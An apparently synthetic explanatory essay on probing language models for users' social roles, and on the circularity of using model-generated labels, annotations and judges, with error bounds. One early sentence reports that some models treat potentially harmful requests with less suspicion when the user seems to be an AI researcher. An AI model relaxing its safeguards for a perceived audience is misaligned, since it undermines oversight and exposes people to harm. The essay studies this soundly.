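# Social-role labels made by language models, and the circularity they bring into probe studies

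## Social roles, probes and the missing labels

Chatbots that run on language models adapt their answers to the person who seems to be asking, and some interpretability researchers try to work out from the model's internal numbers who it has assumed that person to be. For example, either a nurse or a patient might ask how much paracetamol an adult with a damaged liver can take in a day. To find out which of the two the model has assumed, a researcher can train a small classifier on those numbers to tell nurses from patients. This requires hundreds or thousands of conversations in which someone has labelled the speaker as one or the other, and such conversations are scarce. Researchers therefore usually have a second language model label existing conversations or write new ones. It is then hard to say what the classifier proves, because its labels came from a model.

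The assumption about the user can change the answer. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *user awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can state lower confidence about their own behaviour and treat potentially harmful requests with less suspicion when the inferred user is a recognised AI researcher.

A *social role* is the part a speaker plays towards others, such as student, patient, customer or expert. It depends on the other party and the topic. For example, a nurse is an expert to her patients but a beginner to her tax adviser. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found signs of this dependence inside three small open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download and inspect). They took questions from 20 professions, added a sentence in which the user claims a job, and measured how far the model's internal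 state leaned towards "expert". For nearly every profession, the score was higher when the claimed job fitted the question than when it came from an unrelated field, so a job title alone does not determine the role.

The word "role" has two other uses in this literature. Chat software divides a conversation into turns with tags such as "user" and "assistant", and engineers call those roles too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses "role" for each of 275 characters that a model can play, such as gamer and oracle. Those characters answer the questions in a conversation, whereas the nurse and the patient ask them.

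### Probes and user models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called the *activation*, written $h$ below. In a small model, this list has a few thousand numbers. The *subject model* is the model whose activations the researcher studies.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes an activation and predicts a label. Most probes are linear. For two roles the standard choice is logistic regression:

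$$P(\text{nurse} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation and $b$ is a constant. If $w \cdot h + b$ is large and positive, the probability goes to one. If it is large and negative, the probability goes to zero. Geometrically, $w$ picks out a direction in the space of activations, and the probe checks how far along that direction a given conversation lies. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise

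$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the probe's probability for conversation $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that conversation carries the label "nurse" and 0 if it carries "patient". With more than two roles, the probe has a weight vector for each, and the probabilities must add up to one.

A probe with thousands of weights can memorise the labels of a few hundred conversations. Researchers therefore split the data, train on one part and report accuracy on the other. Each conversation should fall entirely within one part, since the probe could otherwise apply a label memorised in training to test tokens from the same conversation. The split protects only against memorising, not against the labeller's errors, because the same labeller usually supplied $y_i$ for both parts. If that labeller calls everyone who uses medical abbreviations a nurse, the probe will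 learn to do the same and still score well on the test.

Even with perfect labels, a probe's score needs interpretation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that the same score can mean different things on different data, because the label may be predictable from the input alone. He also repeats a warning from earlier work that a model may not use the information a probe can decode from its activations. For example, after a model reads the word "ward", its activations will carry some trace of the word whether or not it affects the reply.

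Researchers hope to use a probe to find the *user model*, the subject model's internal representation of the person it is talking to. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines it as the set of inferences that a language model makes about the user during their interaction. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions of the kind just described for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open-weight chatbots, and their causal analysis suggests that these directions help to determine the replies. None of those four attributes is a social role, though education comes close. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also notes that a model's inferences about the user do not sit at a fixed token position, so a researcher who reads the activation at the last token, as many do, can miss them.

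### Labels from the chat format, and labels from nowhere

The label problem has a simple solution for some kinds of role. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wanted probes for the roles that the chat format defines: system instructions, user text, the model's private reasoning, its final answer and tool output. They define a token's role as the tag that encloses it. The experimenter sets the tag and so knows the label with certainty.

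Ordinary conversations would still have made poor training data because the tag and the style of the text always go together. User turns sound like questions and reasoning sounds like analysis, so a probe could score well by recognising style. Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of web text for each model, none written as instructions or chat, and wrapped every passage in each of the five tags, giving about 1,250 sequences. The words are identical in all five copies, so vocabulary cannot help the probe. The researchers discarded the activations of the tags themselves and kept only those of the text inside.

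In many reasoning models, the final answer has to follow a block of reasoning, so it appears later in the text, and a probe might have learned to detect late position instead of the assistant role. To prevent this, the researchers filled the reasoning block with random text and put matching filler before the other roles. They accepted a probe only if it did well on unseen neutral passages and also identified the roles in real conversations, which it had not been trained on.

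Researchers can't run the tag experiment on nurses and patients, because no tag makes a nurse the author of a paragraph. The evidence about a speaker's social role lies mostly in the words themselves, which the tag experiment holds constant. The closest substitute is to add a sentence such as "I'm a nurse" to an otherwise fixed question. The researcher then knows the label again, or at least the role the text claims.

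Probes trained on explicit cues about the user seem to learn something narrow. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 15,000 prompts by putting such cues in front of ordinary tasks, for 13 attributes including gender, education and intent. Probes trained on these prompts reached a macro-F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts in three subject models. (Macro-F1 averages a measure of correct classification over the classes, and 1 is perfect.) The same probes scored only 0.39 to 0.43 on a test set without planted cues, which mixed real conversations with adversarial prompts (written to get round a model's safeguards). Probes trained on this second kind of text scored 0.70 to 0.72 on it and 0.58 to 0.72 on the explicit cues. Part of the drop may be due to the labels, which came from the cues in the first test and from the subject model's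 own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user in the second. Even so, a near-perfect score on prompts with explicit cues is weak evidence that a probe will work on conversations without them.

That leaves real conversations, and most of them have no record of the speaker's role. This record can be missing even in medicine, where much depends on whether a clinician or a layperson is reading. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a Chinese medical benchmark, lists the professional-versus-lay split of HealthBench, a large physician-written benchmark of health conversations, as "not reported". *ClinConsensus* labels 1,496 of its own 2,500 cases as professional-facing, but this label describes the audience a dialogue suits rather than the role of an actual user.

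A record of each person's job would not be enough either, because people can change roles within a conversation. A nurse may ask three questions about a patient on her ward and then a fourth about her own prescription, so a single label for the whole conversation would be wrong for part of it. Subject models can follow such changes quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* describes an experiment in which a user from one age group replaces a user from another partway through the conversation. Probes on Llama-3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, typically register the change within about one turn, and immediately if the text states it. If roles behave like age groups here, and they may not, a probe needs a label for each turn.

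People also hold several roles at once. The nurse can be a daughter and a customer of the company that runs the chatbot. A probe whose probabilities must add up to one treats these roles as mutually exclusive. Using a separate yes-or-no probe for each role avoids this, but each probe needs its own yes-or-no labels.

### Four things that one word covers

Suppose the full question about paracetamol is, "My dad's on paracetamol 1 g qds and his LFTs are up. Is 4 g a day still OK?" Here "qds" means four times a day, and "LFTs" are liver function tests. The sender is a nurse, and says so in a survey. A few people who see only the message agree that she is a family carer, because of "my dad". The subject model explains what a liver test is and warns her not to change "your dose" without seeing a doctor, much as it would for a patient. An *annotator model*, the second language model that reads the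 conversation to assign a label, labels her "doctor" because of the shorthand.

| Quantity | In the example | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated role: what speakers report, or records show | nurse | Does the subject model work out correctly who is asking? |
| Perceived role: what human readers assign from the text alone | family carer | Does the subject model read the text as people would? |
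| The subject model's own belief | patient | What does the subject model assume, and does this change its replies? |
| The annotator model's label | doctor | Can a probe on one model predict another model's reading? |

None of the four answers is absurd. Even the stated role is debatable, since the nurse is arguably asking as a daughter at this moment. Few people care about the last question in the table for its own sake. Researchers collect annotator labels as a stand-in for one of the other three quantities, and it is not always clear which.

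The third quantity matters most for the study of user models. Holmov and colleagues observe that a model's belief about its user "has no external ground truth", because a passport or payslip cannot establish who the model takes the user to be. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, likewise hold that a user representation should match the model's beliefs, as revealed by its later behaviour, even where those beliefs are false. They trained a decoder to answer open-ended questions about the user from the subject model's activations, and excluded gender from its training data. When they tested it on gender in real conversations, it agreed with people's own reports 61% of the time and with the model's revealed belief 73% of the time. Checking it only against the self-reports would therefore have underestimated how well it decodes the user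 model.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives a modest definition of belief for questions with two possible answers. Suppose a model is given the same conversation with several different instructions. It acts as if it holds a belief when a single hidden number between 0 and 1 accounts for whatever its responses have in common, and that number is the degree of belief. For the nurse, one could ask the subject model to recommend a reference book, explain the test result and suggest whom to call next. If all the replies lean towards a layperson as much as one number would predict, it is fair to speak of a belief that she is a layperson. If no single number fits the replies, there may be no stable belief for a probe to find. Choi and colleagues similarly concede that the "true" internal representation may not be a well-defined object.

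A plain statement from the user does not settle this belief. In Fuentes and Mueller's experiments, the expertise score also shifted with cues that should be irrelevant to competence, such as income. Adding a relevant occupation typically narrowed the differences in two models and often widened them in the third, Gemma-2-9B. The evidence is stronger for income than for gender and race, for which the pooled results show no significant differences and the evidence comes more from particular models and occupations. When the text contains little information about the user, the model may use a default. Holmov and colleagues found that the average user representation in all three of their models decoded as a male, European, middle-income user, though with low confidence on those traits.

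Circularity is a worry because the annotator model reads the same words as the subject model and may have learned from much the same text. If both models in the example took prescription shorthand as the sign of a doctor, a probe trained on the annotator's labels could find "doctor" in the subject model's activations with high accuracy, even on the test split, and labeling the nurse a doctor would count as correct. The probe might do just as well in the original example, because the activations carry traces of the shorthand whatever the subject model assumes about the sender. The fault, called *circularity*, is that the researcher tests a claim about a model using model-generated evidence that shares that model's errors.

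## How language models supply role labels for a probe

In the nurse example, a model only read a finished message and named the sender's role. Published studies often use models for more steps. One model may write the conversations, another may discard those that look wrong, and a third may judge whether the finished probe has found anything. Each model works on the previous one's output, so an early mistake can persist to the end.

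### Writing the conversation

The quickest way to get labelled conversations is to generate them with a language model. A researcher picks a role, instructs the *generator model* to write a conversation in which the user has that role, and uses the role as the label, so nobody has to read the conversation to label it.

However, the label records only what the researcher asked for. Let $P_G(x \mid r)$ be the probability that the generator writes conversation $x$ when told to portray role $r$, and let $\pi_r$ be the share of the dataset that the researcher gives to that role. A probe that learns these conversations perfectly will output

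$$P_G(r \mid x) = \frac{P_G(x \mid r)\,\pi_r}{\sum_{r'} P_G(x \mid r')\,\pi_{r'}}$$

Nothing in this formula comes from real users. If the generator always mentions a ward when writing as a nurse and never when writing as a patient, the probe will treat "ward" as almost conclusive evidence of a nurse, even though many real patients write from wards. The researcher also chooses how common each role is in the dataset. If half the examples are nurses, the probe learns a prior probability of one half for that role, which is far too high for a public chatbot.

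Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used this method on a large scale in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They wanted probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status but lacked labelled conversations, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, a chatbot from Meta, write 13,900 of them, averaging 7.5 turns each.

The instructions were short. Those for gender stated that the user was male or female, requested creative topics and added: "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." Without that sentence, the generator might have written hundreds of conversations with no trace of gender, such as ones about how to boil eggs. Real men and women have such conversations too, but the sentence pushes the generator towards whatever it associates with each gender. The instructions for age let the generator decide whether to state the user's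 age. Some of those for education suggested that the user might mention a diploma.

Chen and colleagues initially included non-binary as a third gender group, but dropped it after finding that both the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. A milder stereotype about men or women would be harder to notice, because the conversation would look normal.

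The subject model was the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat, so it had generated some of the conversations on which it was then probed. Those conversations contain the model's own patterns for how a poor person or a teenager talks, and its activations very likely register those patterns.

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured how far generated users are from real ones. They collected about 1,000 real chatbot conversations and had seven simulators play users with the same tasks. Real users typed an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-4o-mini generated 418 when told to be "a human user", and GPT-5.2 generated 2,102 when given a persona to suit the task.

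A persona such as "a newly diagnosed adult with type 2 diabetes" is close to a role instruction, and it made the simulated users less realistic in what they revealed about themselves. Liu and colleagues compared how often real and simulated users disclosed various kinds of personal information, such as relationships and future plans, using a distance that is 0 when the two distributions match:

| Simulator | Told to be "a human user" | Given a persona for the task |
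|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.6 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

A simulator trained on real users' messages came much closer, with a distance of 22.7. A language model identified the disclosures, so these distances may include its errors, though the word counts don't. If role instructions work like personas, a generated nurse will talk about being a nurse more than real nurses do, and a probe trained on the generated text will have an easier task than one trained on real nurses' messages.

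Suppose a researcher wants to train a probe to separate expert from novice Python programmers. A chatbot can list 50 programming tasks and write 400 expert and novice questions about them, with instructions never to mention experience. This removes sentences like "I'm new to Python", but not the other features the chatbot associates with novices, perhaps longer questions or more apologies. The probe can learn those instead.

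### Annotating a conversation

An annotator model reads a finished conversation and picks a role label from a list, so the conversation can be real rather than generated by a model. But the label can be wrong, because it is the annotator's interpretation of the text and may rest on a stereotype or a misunderstood abbreviation.

Chen and colleagues used annotation to check conversations that already had labels. GPT-4 classified the user in each generated conversation, and the researchers counted how often its classification matched the assigned group. The last column below gives the best accuracy their probes reached on held-out conversations, also measured against the assigned labels.

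| Attribute | Groups | Conversations | GPT-4 matched the assigned label | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 4,000 | 88% | 98% |
| Gender | 2 | 2,400 | 93% | 94% |
| Education | 3 | 4,500 | not reported | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 3,000 | 95% | 97% |

Most of the disagreements about age were between neighbouring groups. Children were confused with adolescents in 6.9% of all the age conversations, and adults with older adults in 3.9%. It is not obvious which model was wrong in these cases, because there was no real user whose age could be checked. The 88% therefore measures how often GPT-4 could recover an instruction given to another model.

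Chen and colleagues gave no figure for education because GPT-4 could not conclusively determine a user's education unless the conversation stated it. GPT-4 also conflated high school with earlier schooling. Yet the probe recovered the assigned education level 96% of the time. The probe had thousands of labelled examples from which to learn how these particular generators portray "some schooling", and it is unclear whether GPT-4 had any. I therefore hesitate to conclude that the subject model is better than GPT-4 at identifying a user's education, though it may be.

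The researchers gave two reasons for not using people: reading 13,900 conversations would take too long, and it would be "prone to human bias". They also cited 2023 work by Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, among others, as suggesting that powerful models like GPT-4 annotate text better than crowd workers, who are paid small sums for online tasks. Better annotation in general does not establish that GPT-4 can recognise a sixteen-year-old, and GPT-4 may have biases of its own. People also didn't need to read all 13,900 conversations, since a random few hundred would have given a usable estimate.

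For gender, Chen and colleagues could use human-made labels from PANDORA, a collection of Reddit comments. Its creators had annotated users' gender by hand from the tags that users display beside their names. On 3,044 of these users, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on men and on women) was 85%, nine points below its best score on the generated conversations.

GPT-4 also checked for attributes that nobody had assigned, for instance whether the users who wanted luxury cars were mostly men. For any attribute, it flagged at most 1.3% of conversations. This low rate is reassuring only about the connections that GPT-4 detects, because the check will miss a habit of speech that goes with one gender if GPT-4 classifies it as neutral.

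The wording and placement of a question can greatly change an annotator's labels. Chen and colleagues asked Llama-2-Chat itself to classify the users in the held-out conversations, using the same conversations for each of three prompting methods. When the question came in a user message, the model's answers on gender matched the assigned labels 10% of the time, largely because it declined to guess. The match rate rose to 69% when the question was in a system message, and to 86% when the researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to "I think the gender of this user is", and let the model finish. For education, writing the start of the reply gave the worst result, 45% against 60% for each of the other two methods.

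Liu and colleagues annotated real conversations as well as simulated ones. They did not train a probe, but their prompts show what careful labelling can involve. Their annotator was GPT-5-mini according to the paper's appendix, and GPT-5 according to its main text. For what they call identity, it looked for explicit mentions of six things:

- demographic information, including occupation
- physical information, such as allergies or diseases
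- relationships with family, friends, employers or clients
- past events
- future plans
- worldview

Restricting labels to explicit mentions leaves less room for stereotypes. When the researchers checked 90 conversations by hand, they found errors in under 5% of the identity annotations. But the restriction also leaves many roles unlabelled. In the paracetamol message, "my dad" would count as a relationship, but nothing would count as an occupation, because the nurse never says she is a nurse.

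The researchers added a seventh category, general preferences, after the annotator kept misclassifying remarks like "I like how detailed you are in this plan." An annotator of social roles needs a similar extra category, such as "unclear", or it may assign a role to a speaker who has shown none.

Their prompt for labeling the user's intent has two steps. The annotator first copies out the words in each user turn that contain a question or a command. It then tags each extract from a list of definitions with examples, and can go back to the conversation for context. The same two steps would suit social roles, since a reader could check each label against the copied words. That check would also expose roles assigned to the wrong speaker. In the prompt's worked example, a user writes, "I want you to act as a babysitter." The chatbot is the babysitter, but an annotator that merely spots the word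 could assign the role to the user.

Sometimes the role itself needs a label. *The Granularity Axis* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 75 roles, 15 at each of five levels, from individuals, such as a worried parent, to nations and other very large actors, such as the president of the World Bank. A language model helped draw up the roles and their original levels, and only one author reviewed them.

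Five people then rated the roles without seeing the original levels. Their median rating matched the original for 66 of the 75 roles and was one level higher for the other nine. The new totals per level imply that four roles moved from group to organisation, one from organisation to institution, and four from institution to the top level. Because all nine errors go in the same direction, they look more like the result of a slightly misplaced boundary than of carelessness. They did little harm here, because the order of the levels in the subject models' activations stayed the same after the relabelling. However, the role descriptions helped the raters by sometimes revealing the scale, such as that of a neighbourhood leader who "Thinks about a few hundred households".

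### Discarding doubtful items

A researcher with labels from two models can keep only the conversations on which the models agree. This removes mistakes that only one model made, but not those that both made, such as labeling a nurse as a doctor. It also tends to remove hard cases, so a probe will look better on the remaining conversations than on ordinary ones.

Chen and colleagues apparently did not filter out the conversations whose labels GPT-4 disputed, since their held-out sets contain exactly a fifth of all the conversations. Filtering would have removed about 480 of the 4,000 age conversations. Roughly nine in ten of those lay on the border between child and adolescent or between adult and older adult, where a test of an age probe is most informative.

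Studies of roles that the subject model itself plays face a similar problem to studies that label users, because a model told to answer as a lawyer may ignore the instruction. These studies often filter answers by a single judge's score. Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list their 275 characters and to write five system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) for each. They asked 240 questions per prompt, which produced 1,200 answers per character. GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the answers into full, partial or no role-playing.

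The researchers discarded the answers with no role-playing and averaged the activations over the rest, separately for full and partial role-playing. Each average is a *role vector*, a direction that represents the character. They required at least ten answers for each vector. Each of the three subject models yielded between 377 and 463 vectors out of a possible 550 (two grades for each of 275 characters), so the judge's grades helped determine which characters the analysis contains.

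The grading rule suits some characters better than others. To count as full role-playing, a response must never mention that the model is an AI. This makes sense for a bartender, but one of the characters is a robot, and a model playing a robot convincingly might well mention being an AI.

In Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, the judge's score also determines how much each answer counts. They worked with six occupational roles, including two that are easy to confuse: a lawyer who handles mergers and a professor of corporate law. Every role answered the same questions, 17% of them from its own field. GPT-4.1-mini graded each answer from 0 to 3 for how strongly and naturally it expressed the role, and the researchers took the median of three gradings. Answers below 2 dropped out, as did incoherent ones. For the rest, with score $s_i$, the vector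 is

$$v \propto \sum_{i:\, s_i \ge 2} s_i \,\big(h_i^{\text{role}} - h_i^{\text{default}}\big)$$

where $h_i^{\text{role}}$ is the activation when the model answers question $i$ in the role, and $h_i^{\text{default}}$ is the activation when it answers the same question without one. The subtraction removes much of what the question itself contributes. The researchers computed one vector from questions in the role's own field and another from the remaining questions, and averaged the two equally.

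Taking the median of three gradings reduces random variation in the judge's scores, but it cannot correct a consistent bias. Suppose GPT-4.1-mini gives higher scores to professors who lecture. A brief, dry answer that a real professor would recognise as typical might then score 1 and be discarded, while a lecture scores 3 and gets 1.5 times the weight of an answer that scores 2. This would shift the vector towards the kind of professor the judge scores highly.

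Qin and colleagues tested how much such a filter matters in their study. They measured the rank correlation between a role's level and its position along their axis, where 1 means perfect agreement. Using only the answers that scored 3, instead of all answers, raised the correlation from 0.947 to 0.956 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.946 to 0.950 in Llama-3.1-8B. Their main result therefore hardly depends on the filter, though a finer distinction, like the one between the lawyer and the professor, could be more sensitive to it.

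### Judging the outcome

Many of these studies end by *steering* the subject model, or adding a direction to its activations while it generates replies. A *judge model* usually assesses whether the replies changed as intended. It receives one or more replies and a criterion, and returns a score or a choice. It can wrongly favor replies with superficial signs of a role, such as legal jargon for a lawyer.

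Chen and colleagues also used GPT-4 to judge the steering, by having it match pairs of replies to the groups that the steering was meant to evoke. GPT-4 therefore checked both the labels and the result. If it shares a stereotype with the generators about what women want to hear, the conversations and the steered replies both pass its checks because they contain that stereotype.

Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also used the same criteria to select answers for the vectors and to decide whether steering had worked. Success might then mean only that steering produced answers that the judge scores highly. To guard against this, they scored each answer on the rubrics of all six roles, to see whether the improvement was specific to the intended one. They also asked a judge that was not told the intended role to pick it from the six, and had people check the scores blind. The first two precautions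 can expose a judge that rewards any confident answer, but only the human check can expose one that applies a mistaken standard for lawyers.

Lu and colleagues had a different model, DeepSeek-V3, judge the steering, which helps to the extent that it does not share GPT-4.1-mini's errors. Qin and colleagues compared two judges on the same replies. Both judges scored, from 1 to 5, how far the reasoning in each reply was at the level of institutions instead of individuals. GPT-5.4-mini gave a 2 to all twelve unsteered Llama replies to questions that allowed a personal answer, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave seven of them a 1. But steering towards institutions raised the two judges' average scores by similar amounts, 1.17 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 1.08 for Gemini. Comparing steered and unsteered replies is therefore safer than relying on a single score, at least where a judge is consistently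 strict or lenient.

Qin and colleagues also asked three people to rate replies without knowing how the model had been steered. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-5.4-mini's ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, depending on the subject model and the questions. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings therefore matched human ratings fairly well, but not closely enough to replace them.

Qin and colleagues took their 240 questions from Lu and colleagues, so if those questions suit some roles better than others, both studies will be affected. The table shows who did what in each study.

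| Study | Who wrote the text | Who labelled or graded it | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat | The researchers' instructions set the labels; GPT-4 checked them | GPT-4 |
| Lu and colleagues | The three subject models, under system prompts by Claude Sonnet 4 | The system prompts set the roles; GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Sampedro Mazon and colleagues | The two subject models, under role prompts | The role prompts set the roles; GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers | A judge model with the same criteria; people checked its scores |
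| Qin and colleagues | The four subject models, under role prompts | A language model and one author set the levels; five people checked them | GPT-5.4-mini; Gemini and three people checked it |
| Liu and colleagues | Real users and seven simulators, each with a chatbot | GPT-5-mini; the researchers checked a sample | No probe; the researchers compared real and simulated users |

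## What agreement with model-made labels can and cannot show

Suppose an annotator model labels a few thousand real conversations, and a probe trained on most of them predicts the labels of the rest 95% of the time. Many researchers would conclude that the subject model represents the speaker's role. Chen and colleagues reasoned in much this way when they presented their probes as evidence that a chatbot has a user model. Written out in full, the argument is:

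1. The probe predicts the labels of conversations outside its training data.
2. The labels are right.
3. So the activations carry the speaker's role.
4. If a simple probe can read something from a model's activations, the model represents it and uses it.
5. So the subject model represents the speaker's role and uses it.

Only line 1 is a measurement, and researchers can make it more demanding. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models assign responsibility and blame, sorts short stories into eight scenario types and tests each probe on a type absent from its training data. For social roles, researchers could similarly hold out every conversation on one topic, such as medication. A probe that had only learned to associate drug names with nurses would gain nothing from that association on other topics. But this leaves line 2 untested, as would any split of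 the data.

### From "decodable" to "used"

Line 4 can fail even if every label is right. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Bürger and colleagues, who recorded a model's activations on statements labeled true or false according to the facts, and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. The classifier does well on activations from the early to middle layers, and *Understanding Large Language Models* concludes that the model is determining the truth of a statement at that stage, even in some cases where it goes on to answer incorrectly. I think this conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The classifier's success shows that something in those layers separates true statements from false ones, but not that the later layers use it.

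The same gap exists for roles. A model computes its activations from the text, and Garg cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no representation can carry more information about a target than its input does. If "1 g qds" distinguishes nurses from patients in the text, a probe that finds this distinction in the activations shows that the network has kept it in a form the probe can read. Garg also notes that probes can reach high accuracy on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing about roles.

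Chen and colleagues partly answered this. Their probes generally became more accurate in deeper layers, which they took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up information from the raw text. The trend does suggest that the network's processing makes the attribute easier to read, but it may do the same for many properties of a text, including some that never affect a reply.

Before reading the activations, they appended the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or age, and so on) to the conversation, which may have prompted the model to work out an attribute it would otherwise have ignored. They also trained probes on the end of the user's last message, without the added words. These probes were slightly less accurate (91–96% instead of 94–98%) but worked better for steering the replies, so the probe that reads an attribute best need not be the one that best captures what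 the model uses. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* sensibly separates the question of whether a probe can decode a dimension of blame from the question of whether changing the activations along that dimension alters the model's judgments as theory predicts.

The word "right" in line 2 is ambiguous, because a label can be right about the speaker but wrong about the user model. Suppose a nurse sent the paracetamol message and the subject model believes she is a patient. A probe trained on hospital records could correctly identify her as a nurse, but that would not show what the subject model believes. Even perfect records would therefore not establish line 5.

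### How accurate the probe can be

Now suppose some labels are wrong about the speaker. Let $a$ be the share of conversations labeled correctly, and $A$ the share where the probe agrees with the label. The researcher can measure $A$ but wants to know $T$, the share where the probe is right.

With two roles, the probe is right when it agrees with a right label or disagrees with a wrong one. Let $x$ be the share of conversations on which the label is wrong and the probe agrees with it. Then the probe agrees with a right label on $A - x$ of the conversations and disagrees with a wrong one on $1 - a - x$, so

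$$T = (A - x) + (1 - a - x) = 1 + A - a - 2x$$

Nobody can observe $x$ without knowing the true roles, but it has limits. It can't exceed $1 - a$, because that is the share of wrong labels. It also can't be less than $A - a$ (or less than zero), because the probe can agree with right labels on at most $a$ of the conversations. Putting these limits into the equation gives

$$a + A - 1 \;\le\; T \;\le\; 1 - |a - A|$$

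The lower limit assumes that $a + A$ is at least 1, which should be true of any useful study. With more than two roles, both limits still hold, but the equation for $T$ gives only a maximum, because the probe and the label can disagree and both be wrong.

Suppose a probe agrees with 95% of the labels ($A = 0.95$) and 80% of the labels are correct ($a = 0.80$). Of 1,000 conversations, 800 have the right label and 200 the wrong one, and the probe disagrees with the label on 50. At best, all 50 disagreements correct wrong labels, and the probe is right on 850 conversations. At worst, all 50 fall on correct labels, and it is right on only 750. Its true accuracy is therefore between 0.75 and 0.85, and it reproduces at least 150 of the 200 labeling mistakes.

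Higher agreement would not make this probe much better. At $A = 0.99$, its accuracy would be between 0.79 and 0.81, and at perfect agreement it would be exactly 0.80. High agreement keeps the probe's accuracy close to that of the labels. Once $A$ exceeds $a$, each further point of agreement lowers the probe's maximum possible accuracy by one point.

If the probe's mistakes were unrelated to the annotator's, the two would agree on $aT + (1-a)(1-T)$ of the conversations, where $a$ is the annotator's accuracy and $T$ is the probe's. With $a = 0.80$, this is at most 0.80, even for a perfect probe. An agreement of 0.95 therefore rules out unrelated mistakes and is evidence that the probe has learned the annotator's errors.

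Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate a new test for a disease against an older, imperfect one. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) derives the tightest possible limits on the new test's accuracy when both tests have two possible results. In one example, the older test is right 90% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and the two tests agree 90% of the time. The new test could then be right anywhere from 80% to 100% of the time. It could therefore be more accurate than the older test, which a conventional comparison can never show.

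The range narrows if the tests have what Obradović calls a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the older test is wrong, the new one is more likely than not to make the same mistake. In his example, the new test's accuracy is then at most 90%, the rate of agreement. More generally, if a two-class probe copies at least half of the wrong labels, $x$ is at least $(1-a)/2$, and the equation for $T$ gives $T \le A$. Agreement is then the maximum possible value of the probe's accuracy, though researchers often report it as if it were the best estimate.

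The difference can matter in practice. Obradović reanalysed a rapid COVID-19 test that had apparently missed 15.4% of infections when judged against PCR tests. Assuming that PCR misses 10% of infections but never gives a false alarm, he estimated that the rapid test really missed between 20% and 23.9%. One reason to expect shared errors is that both tests typically use swabs from the same place, so if the virus isn't there, both will probably miss it. Similarly, the annotator and the subject model read the same message, so both may miss the nurse's job if she never mentions it.

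A classifier that does no better than chance can look good in this way. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that was right half the time on each of two classes. The reference labels were right 70% of the time, and the classifier repeated every error in them, so the two agreed 80% of the time. With that much agreement, 50% is the lowest accuracy the limits above allow, since $0.70 + 0.80 - 1 = 0.50$.

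To use these limits, a researcher needs to know $a$. Obradović acknowledges that this looks like a vicious circle, because checking the older test seems to require another test of known accuracy, and so on. But a rough value is enough. If $a$ is between 0.75 and 0.85 and $A$ is 0.95, the probe's accuracy is between 0.70 and 0.90. The rough value still has to come from outside the models. The 88–95% rates at which GPT-4 matched the assigned labels in Chen and colleagues' study can't serve as $a$, because they also measure agreement between models.

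The value of $a$ also depends on what the label is supposed to match. An annotator might match speakers' stated roles 80% of the time and human readers' impressions 95% of the time. The same probe, with $A = 0.95$, would then be 75–85% accurate about stated roles and 90–100% accurate about perceived ones. Generated conversations have no speaker to state a role, so $a$ can only be measured against human readers' impressions or another standard the researcher has chosen.

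### Random and systematic errors

Two sets of labels can be equally accurate and have opposite effects on a probe. Suppose a large dataset includes 1,000 users who post code, 700 of them professional developers and 300 students. The annotator labels all 1,000 as developers, which is correct for 70% of them. A probe that learns to do the same will agree with the annotator on every one of these users, but it will have the same 70% accuracy and will not identify any of the students.

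Now suppose a different annotator can tell students from developers perfectly, but a software fault then flips 30% of its labels at random. It is also right 70% of the time. About 210 developers now have the label "student", and about 90 students have the label "developer". If the activations separate the two groups cleanly, the probe's best policy is still to call the developers developers and the students students, because most of the labels in each group are right. With enough data, and a suitable way of training, the results would be:

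| | Annotator calls everyone a developer | Fault flips 30% of labels at random |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Probe's agreement with the labels | 100% | 70% |
| Probe's true accuracy | 70% | 100% |
| Students the probe finds | 0 of 300 | 300 of 300 |

A researcher who saw only the agreement would choose the wrong probe.

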